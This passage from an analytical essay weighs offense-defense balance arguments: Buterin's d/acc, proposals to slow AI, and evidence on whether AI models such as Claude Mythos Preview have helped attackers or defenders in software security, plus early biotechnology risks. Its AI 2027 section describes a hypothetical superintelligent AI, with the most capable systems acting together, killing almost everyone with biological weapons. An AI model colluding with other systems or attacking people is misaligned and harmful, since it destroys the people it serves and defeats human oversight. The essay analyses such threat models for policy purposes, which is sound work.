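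### Does easy defense protect freedom?

The fourth premise rests on a historical claim. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and Buterin thinks it survived partly because mountains made it hard to invade. He makes the same claim about Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where, in James C. Scott's account, people long lived outside the control of states. He contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppe, where open terrain made invasion easy. He thinks the best places are those where trade is easy and invasion is difficult, such as Switzerland and the island states.

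These are a few favorable examples. Testing the claim would require comparing mountainous and open regions in general, including mountainous ones with harsh rulers. Jervis's work on fortifications raises another doubt, since a state that secures its own border may be freer to threaten its neighbors.

Buterin (2025) later narrowed the claim in *d/acc*, writing that he wants defense like Switzerland's or Zomia's, not like that of medieval lords in their castles. A castle favors defense, but it protects the lord who owns it, including from the people he rules. The fourth premise therefore requires both a balance that favors defense and defenses that ordinary people can own and operate.

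### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into four domains.

| Domain | Threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, broken supply chains | Resilient infrastructure, satellite internet, local production |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, faster vaccines |
| Cyber | Theft, hacking | Secure chips, software that isolates programs from each other, cryptographic proofs of identity |
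| Information | Scams, misinformation | Crowdsourced fact-checks, prediction markets, warnings in digital wallets |

In the physical domain, he considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile defense. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from disrupted supply chains, and he sees little risk that tools for living without those supply chains would help an attacker. The premise that technologies can be sorted into offensive and defensive ones is most plausible for tools like these.

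The cyber and information domains differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Someone who empties another person's digital wallet is plainly a thief, but two political camps may each regard the other as the source of misinformation. The offense-defense balance has no clear meaning where people can't agree which side is the attacker.

Buterin recommends tools that do not require a central judge, such as Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X that shows notes approved by users across the political spectrum. He admits that some of these technologies only loosely count as "defense", because they mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement.

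### The condition against central control

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) splits the proposal into two axes, defense versus offense and small groups versus big groups. A technology can favor defense without favoring small groups, or the reverse. A national missile shield is defensive but needs a central operator, while a small group might be able to release an engineered pathogen. Buterin therefore asks for technology that favors both defense and small groups, and his 2025 essay explains what he thinks goes wrong when one is missing.

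If people spread technology widely but ignore the offense-defense balance, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe and a risk that someone will take power as its protector and never give it up. If they pursue defense through central control, the central authority may become the source of danger. Buterin points to Covid, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research that makes viruses more dangerous, and to the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He thinks slowing technology down fails because whoever cheats gets ahead.

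The Covid examples show that central bodies make serious mistakes, but not that decentralized protection would have done better. Some defenses, such as building codes for ventilation, also need an authority to enforce them. Buterin also cites his own social media polls, in which people chose between a ten-year delay in advanced AI for everyone and a monopoly with a ten-year head start. A majority chose delay in all nine polls. The samples were small and came from people who follow such debates online, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

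One response to the danger of a black ball in Bostrom's urn is surveillance strict enough to catch every small group that might misuse it. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves. In terms of the strategic models, such defenses lower the chance that each attempt succeeds, while surveillance lowers the number of attempts. Buterin argues that states would not accept universal surveillance unless there were a single dominant power, and that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack.

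d/acc makes defensive technology harder to fund because it favors open designs. Buterin acknowledges that these leave little room for profit, since anyone can copy them, so many defensive projects need donations or public funding. In one scheme he has proposed, jurors compare the value of pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands more. This helps decide how to divide the money, but it does less about Leigh's problem, that each country and company would prefer someone else to pay.

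### When defense is too slow

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin did not claim that d/acc would be enough to handle superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He distrusted plans for a single global organization to build it. He also doubted that many competing AI systems would stay in balance, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. He preferred tools that extend human thinking, eventually including direct connections between brains and computers.

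The criticism he later called the most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that people could build all these defenses if they had fifty years to prepare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. They concluded that people also have to slow the development of dangerous technology. In 2025 he proposed two ways to do this.

The first is legal liability. Buterin would hold users liable for harm done with AI. Because many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold liable the companies that build the AI or offer it as a service. He adds a less familiar target, the owners of equipment that an AI takes over during an attack. A company with badly secured servers would then pay for some of the harm they helped cause, which gives it a reason to secure them. Liability is less effective against militaries, which Buterin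 considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

If liability is too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies each signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own military. The system would not cover consumer devices. Any one of the three bodies could still stop most of the world's AI computing, so the proposal would centralize a large amount of power despite aiming to avoid doing so.

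Buterin describes both measures as stopgaps, since he expects that whatever runs on a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years. If a defense against misuse on laptops takes eight years to deploy, attackers have three years before it is in place. A two-year pause that delays the laptop version by two years shortens that gap to one year if work on the defense continues. If the defensive work stops during the pause too, the gap remains three years.

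Buterin's support for slowing AI has since become more specific. According to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, Buterin wrote in November 2026 that a slowdown in building ever larger AI data centers seemed "quite net good". He argued that the delay would be short, because better algorithms would let existing data centers do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, and that people could use the time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks. He added that slowing AI by a year would slow scientific research by much less than a year, because research has many other bottlenecks.

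If AI drives new attacks while laboratory work, manufacturing and installation limit new defenses, slowing AI delays attack more than defense. The same bottlenecks would limit how much AI can help defenders catch up, which makes Buterin's more optimistic predictions less plausible.

### Defense against a more capable AI

Those predictions come from his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly unchanged. He argues that if that AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI should be able to install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

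He estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, early warning to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to immunity in the airways 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold. A measles case infects roughly 15 people where nobody is immune, so that number would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

The result depends on almost everyone having the protection. If half of all transmission happens in places without better air, the fourfold cut shrinks to 1.6-fold and the total reduction to about sevenfold. Each measles case would then infect about two people, so the disease would keep spreading.

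Buterin argues that the defense need not be perfect, because a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. Like the threat of retaliation in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this deterrent works only against an attacker with something to lose.

The defenses also have to survive other kinds of attack. Buterin names three conditions:

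- Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security.
- The AI must be unable to disable all their defenses at once by hacking.
- It must be unable to persuade people that they do not need to defend themselves.

If each condition independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all three would hold only about 51 percent of the time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher similarly question whether defenses will be sufficient in every domain. Buterin's reply gives them some support. He says his biological arguments do not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, but he maintains that neither could produce the sudden, complete victory in the scenario and that people could more easily see how to defend against them.

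More broadly, he answers that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, though he does not think that releasing a model openly is enough to justify advancing the frontier. In *AI 2027*, however, the most capable AI systems act together, so people would have to rely for defense on weaker systems or on members of the coalition that wants to kill them.

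A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* raised another objection, asking why anyone should expect such defenses to exist in advance when governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous even after Covid. Longer timelines strengthen Buterin's argument, as he says himself, but only if people use the extra time.

### The transition in computer security

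Buterin is most confident about computer security. He expects that developers will eventually use AI to find every serious flaw in a program before they release it, which corresponds to the high-effort end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten-flaw model. Buterin accepts that attackers would benefit in the short term if they alone had the best tools.

Buterin repeated the prediction in September 2026, calling the field "naturally defense-favoring" once people organize themselves properly, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. He said developers would have to prove mathematically that whole programs are secure. He noted that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still omit something important. A proof doesn't protect against attacks the definition omits.

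*The End-State Fallacy*, by Lahav, who heads the security company Irregular, objects to planning around the long run. It argues that AI is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity, and that the next few years will not resemble the eventual equilibrium. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) also expect defense to win eventually, after what may be a few years of constant hacks. They think phones and browsers will do well because companies can update them quickly, while cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems will lag behind.

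This is consistent with d/acc, and Lahav's remedy, "Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration", closely resembles it. But it changes which work should be funded first. If defense will probably win eventually anyway, the most useful work is shortening the defense lag for systems that are hard to update.

### Safer substitutes

Sandbrink and colleagues recommend delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing three kinds that lower it, which they call safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Their leading example is climate policy, where governments have favored low-emission technologies over more damaging ones.

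Climate change illustrates all three kinds. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a power station is a safety technology, because it makes the risky technology itself less harmful. A sea wall is a defensive technology, because it protects people from one effect of emissions without reducing emissions. A solar panel is a substitute, because it supplies the same electricity without the emissions.

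The argument for substitutes does not depend on the offense-defense balance in the same way as the argument for d/acc. A sea wall is worth building only if it holds back enough water to justify its cost, whereas a solar panel reduces the danger at its source. Similarly, a laboratory method that gave researchers the results they need without using a dangerous virus would leave fewer dangerous samples to steal or release by accident, even if defenses against the virus did not improve. Substitutes work less well against someone who wants the harmful effect, because that person has no reason to switch.

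Sandbrink and colleagues say that differential technology development requires someone who can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and someone who can change when technologies arrive. They find that both are "sometimes viable", a weaker claim than Buterin needs if he wants to guide technology as a whole. In an earlier version of their paper, they also argue that the approach can help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Funders can then respond to observed damage, with less need to predict it, as long as the first damage is survivable.

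The revised paper is more modest than the first version. Its title changed from calling differential technology development a "responsible innovation principle" to calling it an "innovation governance consideration". The revised abstract adds that differential technology development cannot replace broader oversight and is one way to generate options for people to weigh.

### Spreading some technologies and restricting others

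In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose widening access to defense-dominant technologies and restricting access to offense-dominant ones that could cause a catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe from a dangerous technology rises with the number of organizations that have it. Suppose that each organization has a 0.01 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, whether through malice, theft or carelessness. The yearly risk is about 1 percent with 100 such organizations and about 63 percent with 10,000. Spreading a purely defensive tool has the opposite effect, because each new holder is one more protected target.

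Buterin agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about spreading defensive tools but disagrees about restriction, which requires someone to decide who gets access and enforce the decision. He fears that keeping advanced AI in a few hands will create a dominant actor that others cannot defend against. Applying their rule too loosely carries the opposite danger, because nobody can recall a technology once enough people have copies.

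In October 2026 Buterin backed a form of restriction that fits d/acc better. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had removed material on hacking from the training data of a new Kimi model while keeping the model's general coding skills. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, Buterin argued that limiting what a model can do is much less serious than limiting who may use it. He feared a society in which access to AI depends on credentials and nationality.

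The measure had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still did better than its predecessor. General coding skill evidently carries over to hacking, so removing the offensive part of a dual-use technology can leave much of the danger. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let outsiders run and modify it, so an attacker could try to train the missing skills back in. Such a filter mainly gives defenders time to repair old software.

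### What to do when the balance is unknown

These proposals agree on how to treat clear cases, such as an air filter or a recipe for a deadly virus. They give less guidance on technologies such as an AI model that designs new proteins, which might help vaccine developers more than people who want to make toxins, or the reverse.

Under d/acc, a funder could leave that question open and spend money on related tools that are unlikely to help attackers, such as ventilation. Buterin's treatment of AI itself suggests that he would avoid both a race to improve the model and a monopoly over it, and use any delay to strengthen defenses. Under Sandbrink and colleagues' approach, the funder would look for a safer way to get the same medical benefits and change course as evidence of the model's effects came in.

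The access rule in *Superintelligence Strategy* needs a default for such cases, because it depends on a classification that nobody can yet make. Suppose that releasing the model has a value of 20 if it favors defense and -100 if it favors offense, while restricting it has a value of 0 either way. Releasing it is then better only if the chance that it favors offense is below about 17 percent. The case for waiting is stronger if new evidence will arrive soon, since a developer can release a restricted model later but cannot take back a published one. It is weaker if attackers are likely to build their own version in the meantime, because restriction would then mostly keep the model from defenders.

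## Is AI moving the balance in computer security?

Buterin expects AI to favor defenders in computer security eventually, while Lahav thinks it is currently helping attackers faster than defenders. People can check these claims more directly than claims about most technologies because public databases list software flaws and when attackers first used them, and AI models with new hacking skills have known release dates.

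The harm a software flaw does depends on four steps. Someone finds the flaw. An attacker develops an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a program do something its owner did not allow. The developer writes a patch that removes the flaw, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. AI could help defenders more at some steps and attackers more at others.

### What researchers expected in 2025

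In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University took nine arguments that computer networks favor defense and nine that they favor offense, and asked how AI would change each. Defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them and can restore damaged systems. Attackers choose the target, the time and the goal, and they don't have to keep a business running while they work. Lohn also examined 48 further claims about how cyber conflict works. Lohn identified 44 expected effects of AI in total and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer.

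A cost ratio would be hard to calculate here because estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn therefore asks which way AI will shift the balance from wherever it now stands.

Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders more, because it let them monitor more activity and respond in real time. Withers named three developments that could reverse this:

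- **Running costs.** The most capable AI needs a lot of computing power each time someone uses it. Defenders may not be able to afford it for everything they own, while attackers can concentrate on a few targets.
- **Full automation.** Sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which helps to explain why cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI that could run a whole attack would remove that limit.
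- **Unreliability.** Mistakes by an AI system matter less to an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage.

If a thorough AI search of one system costs $10,000, a company with 1,000 systems would pay $10 million to search them all, while an attacker who picks ten would pay $100,000. The defenders' cost disadvantage is smaller for widely used software, since one search by the developer can protect every customer. The comparison applies most to programs that an organization wrote for itself.

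In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone are more pessimistic about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Many of these organizations have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets.

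By making attacks cheaper, AI could expose small firms that are now protected because attacking them costs more than it is likely to return. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $20,000 of skilled labor and has a 10 percent chance of yielding $100,000. The expected return is only $10,000, so a profit-seeking attacker leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the firm's defenses are no weaker. According to Murphy and Stone, models of offense-defense scaling assume that defenders will invest when the threat grows, but many of these firms will probably do so only after an attack has hurt them.

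### Finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It had trained an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations to secure their own software and open-source programs (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also committed up to $100 million in free usage. The project was differential technology development on a small scale, since its purpose was to get fixes out before attackers had comparable tools.

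The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Software makers soon had far more flaws to deal with. Techzine reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source programs found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious.

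These totals do not show how much better the new model was at searching, because spending on searches rose at the same time. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but the research group Epoch AI, which reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), thought earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. It thought the new model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws matter, which save time for the people who check the results.

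The open-source program curl offers a more telling comparison because it is heavily audited and other AI tools had already searched it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

AI can also help defenders block outsiders' access to code that might contain flaws. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic study that searched 25 open-source projects for code exposed to outsiders without good reason. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, responded with a version in which someone who has not logged in can no longer reach about 20 percent of the code. This kind of change protects against every unknown flaw in that code, much like the repairs in Majumdar and Chavan's model that stop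 a whole family of attacks.

Defenders gain most when they find a flaw before anyone uses the product. Suppose an AI search finds a serious weakness in a proposed encryption standard that nobody has deployed yet. The designers can withdraw the proposal, and no user has to install anything. If the same weakness were discovered after millions of devices relied on the standard, each device would need an update, and attackers could exploit the weakness on any device that hadn't been updated.

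Defenders have gained more than attackers from AI at this step, partly because they had the best model first, but that lead may already be over. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to seven months in hacking skill, down from six to ten months. If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, attackers could have had an equivalent between August and November 2026.

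### Exploiting flaws

Mythos Preview's advance was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Only one of the tests was explicitly about defense, so the index provides little evidence on whether defensive skills improved as fast. Skill at exploitation also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

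In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the model was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attacks on simulated networks. On one network, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. As Quinn noted, AISI could not determine whether the model could do the same to a well-defended system.

Criminals have begun to use AI for this step too. In May 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had caught an attacker with an exploit for an unknown flaw. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI, which would make this the first such case it has caught. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this.

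Attackers seem to gain more from flaws that are already public. They can learn of a flaw from a patch or a public warning, then use it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group examined flaws disclosed and exploited from January 2025 to August 2026. The group suggests that attackers may be using AI to analyze patches and announcements faster, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week.

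That speed is now common for the flaws attackers choose to exploit. The security company Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71 percent of exploitation began within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

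Counts of exploit code posted online are a poorer guide. Rapid7 found that 76 percent more newly disclosed flaws had such code in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But Peterson (2026), who reviews such postings for the security company VulnCheck, finds in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that AI-generated fakes are now common and that many postings contain no exploit.

### Writing and installing patches

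Large software companies are fixing far more flaws than before. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026). These companies have paid staff who can check reports and test changes.

The volunteers who maintain many open-source programs have struggled to keep up. By May 2026 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, according to *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026). Patches took about two weeks on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd and criticized Anthropic for withholding details that would let others check its claims.

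The gap between findings and fixes has widened since. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck examined the public list where Anthropic records what its open-source scans find. By November 2, the list had 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. It had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months. Many findings do not matter. The curl maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess.

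The list probably understates the number of fixes, since Anthropic updates it rarely and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaw records to Anthropic's work. Glasswing's wider results look better, but still include far more flaws than patches. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches for about 135,000 flaws. The ratio is about 7 percent, but the share of flaws fixed could be higher because one patch can fix several.

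AI can help write patches as well as find flaws. Anthropic said customers of its Claude Security product had used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, CyberScoop reported in May. Companies that own their code can get flaws fixed more easily than outsiders who report them to a volunteer, because the companies don't have to wait for someone else to accept the change.

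Installing patches takes even longer. Poireault reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median time to patch of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others. If exploitation starts on day 3 and half of the affected systems are still unpatched on day 87, attackers have at least 84 days to use the flaw against that half. This is only a rough estimate of the defense lag, because Moody's and Rapid7 studied different sets of flaws.

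Some organizations are much faster. Customers of the security company Synack took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw in 2024 and 38 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). These customers pay for continuous testing, so they are probably more careful than most. Even 38 days would be much longer than the three days that the US government now recommends for the most urgent flaws.

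A patch helps organizations that install it quickly but can harm those that don't, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. When AI finds more flaws and developers publish more patches, organizations that patch quickly become safer, while slower ones may become easier to attack.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that the difference goes beyond slow organizations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the argument, which has three parts:

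1. An attack has a clear test of success. The exploit works or it doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a signal. A defensive measure often has no clear sign that it has worked.
2. A failed attack usually costs the attacker little. A failed defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect, for example when a faulty patch cuts off remote access for the whole staff.
3. Because mistakes are so costly and success is hard to measure, a person has to approve each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Attackers can let their tools run.

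The argument is similar to Withers's point about unreliable AI. It is strong for defense on live networks but weaker for developers searching their own code, who also have a clear test. A working exploit confirms the flaw, and running it again after patching shows whether the patch stops it. Developers can try the patch on a copy of the program before anyone depends on it.

Alongside Chismon's warning, Martin observes that software makers had issued patches at record rates in the preceding months, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This is compatible with the warning, though it seems to contradict it. The record patches come from the steps that defenders can automate, while Chismon's argument mainly concerns what happens after a developer publishes a patch.

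It also suggests which defensive work AI can take over first. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks such as summarizing reports of threats, and judging other tasks partly by how far a mistake would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The NCSC is building a national system called Cyber Shield in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon does not think organizations can rely on such agents yet.

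### Have attacks increased?

Two datasets allow a comparison between 2025 and 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's figures run to August, and the VulnCheck records that Garrity used in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) run to June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives the VulnCheck total for 2025.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
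|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.6 | 17.6 | +67% |
| Exploited zero days per month (Google) | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| Newly exploited flaws per month (VulnCheck) | 74 | 83 | +12% |
| Share exploited by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 29% | 23% | −6 points |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days | 80 days | −33% |

Exploitation rose in both datasets, but by different amounts. VulnCheck counts any flaw when evidence of its exploitation first appears, even if the flaw is years old. Google's total is much smaller and seems to cover only flaws disclosed in the same period. VulnCheck's 12 percent increase is also close to the 15 percent increase it recorded in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

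Disclosures of software flaws grew faster. Google counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and attackers had used only about one in 431 of the year's flaws. This low share is weak evidence that defenders are winning. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks both disclosed and exploited flaws, does not calculate the ratio between them, partly because more organizations can now register flaws, so the number of records grows even if software gets no worse.

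Attackers do not seem much more likely to use a flaw found with AI than any other flaw. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same share as for flaws in general. In November VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers may take months to use a flaw, and investigators may take longer to notice, so these shares will probably rise.

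Later reports give a mixed picture of attacks overall. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational role in only 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and one of its vice presidents said that the surge in discovery had not led to a surge in exploitation. But the number of US victims named on the websites of ransomware gangs, who lock or steal data for money, rose 26 percent, from 881 in the second quarter to 1,112 in the third. The second-quarter figure comes from Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026). One quarter is too short to show a trend, and the count includes only the victims that gangs chose to name.

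Data on flaws also exclude attacks that don't exploit a flaw. In the second quarter, almost a third of the incidents Rapid7 handled involved fake prompts that tricked people into running harmful commands. AI could make such deception easier without changing any number in the table.

Murphy and Stone's account may explain the small rise. If a shortage of skilled people limited attacks before AI, attackers already had more flaws than they could use, and finding more would not lead to many more attacks. Likewise, fixing thousands of flaws may not reduce attacks much until usable ones become scarce. The effort needed to carry out an attack then matters more than the number of flaws, and none of these sources measures that effort.

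### A temporary advantage or a lasting one?

In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects a "critical window of risk" and then, once developers use AI routinely, code that is harder to exploit than ever. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, the attacker also gains first and the defender later.

The evidence so far fits only part of the scaling model, which predicts that attackers will at first find more flaws that defenders have missed. Google's count of exploited zero days did rise, but VulnCheck's figures imply a small fall in flaws exploited by the day of publication, from about 128 per half-year in 2025 to about 116 in the first half of 2026. The clearer increase is in exploited flaws that defenders already knew about, which went from fewer than three a month to between six and seven in Google's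 data. Attackers are therefore gaining more from the defense lag than from better searching. The scaling model cannot produce this increase, because in it a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it.

Evidence for the later, defensive stage comes from only a few programs. The curl results are what one would expect if defenders had already found most of the flaws that current AI can find, but AI was still finding hundreds in Firefox. More capable models might find further flaws in both.

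The overlap between independent searches would help show what share of a program's flaws defenders have found. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in the same program. If five are the same, each team has found about 5 percent of the flaws, so the total is around 2,000. If 80 are the same, the total is only about 125. In the scaling model, further growth on both sides starts to help the defender once each side finds half of the flaws, so an overlap above 50 percent would be a good sign for defenders. Anthropic had marked about 4 percent of its open-source findings as duplicates by November. This figure is a poor substitute for a proper test because maintainers had not assessed most of the findings, but it does not suggest that defenders are close to finding every flaw. Teams that use the same AI model would overlap more than independent teams, which would make the estimated total too low.

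The attacker's advantage could last if new code keeps adding flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Attackers are confirmed to have exploited only a handful so far. Researchers could measure the effect of new code by searching the same program repeatedly with the same model and budget. The number of serious flaws found per search should fall if the advantage is temporary and stay level if new code adds flaws as fast as developers fix them.

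Even after nearly all of a program's flaws have been fixed, someone running last year's version can still be attacked through them. The most useful data would compare losses from attacks at organizations that patch within days with losses at those that take months. If the attacker's advantage is temporary, losses should fall first at the fast organizations and later at the slow ones, as automatic updates and safer software reach them. If losses keep rising at the slow organizations while the fast ones improve, AI has made the balance depend more on who the defender is. Moody's patching times can serve as a baseline, since they are based on data from February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

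## Does biotechnology favor the attacker?

A software company can send a patch to every customer at almost no cost. With a contagious disease, easy copying helps the attacker instead, because the pathogen reproduces on its own, while defenders have to manufacture every dose of a vaccine, deliver it and find someone willing to take it.

### Why a release is hard to stop

If each case infects six others, one case leads to six more, then 36, and the sixth round of infection adds about 47,000. If the response comes two rounds late, the outbreak is 36 times as large. This growth takes no further effort from the attacker, so a contest success function fits the work before a release much better than what happens afterward.

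Defenders need time to recognize a new disease, develop a countermeasure and distribute it. Scientists responded quickly to Covid-19. Clancy notes that roughly one in every 20 to 25 papers published in 2020 related to the disease, and considers mRNA vaccines the most effective measure for reducing deaths from it. But *The Economist* estimated about 10 million excess deaths in 2021, when vaccines already existed. Most technology spreads far more slowly than those vaccines did. Clancy estimates that the gains from a typical invention take about 54 years to spread from the leading scientific countries to the average person in the world, whereas a pandemic takes weeks or months.

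Deliberate design might make the problem worse, because a designer need not accept the trade-offs that limit natural pathogens. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh points out that a natural pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly has less chance to spread, and that no existing disease combines the worst levels of every dangerous trait.

### What holds attackers back

The attacker has these advantages only after someone has made and released a working pathogen. Before that, skill has been a bigger obstacle than materials, according to a 2014 book on bioweapons by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that Clancy cites. Designs that look good on a screen often fail in the laboratory, so an attacker has to experiment. Secretly testing how a disease spreads between people is also hard, because the test could expose the plot or start the outbreak early.

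Self-replication is a problem for attackers too, because they lose control of the weapon once it spreads. It can reach their families, their supporters and their own country. This should deter most governments, and any group with a population it wants to protect, but not people who don't care whether they survive.

Few people want to cause mass death, which makes it hard to recruit skilled staff. Clancy builds a small model on this point. New technology is expensive at first, so large organizations can use it $T$ years before small groups can. If only small groups attack, defenders always have a more recent set of capabilities to draw on. With a growth rate of $g$ a year in the stock of capabilities, and with $s$ and $o$ as the shares of them that are defensive and offensive, the ratio of usable defensive to usable offensive capabilities is

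$$\frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T.$$

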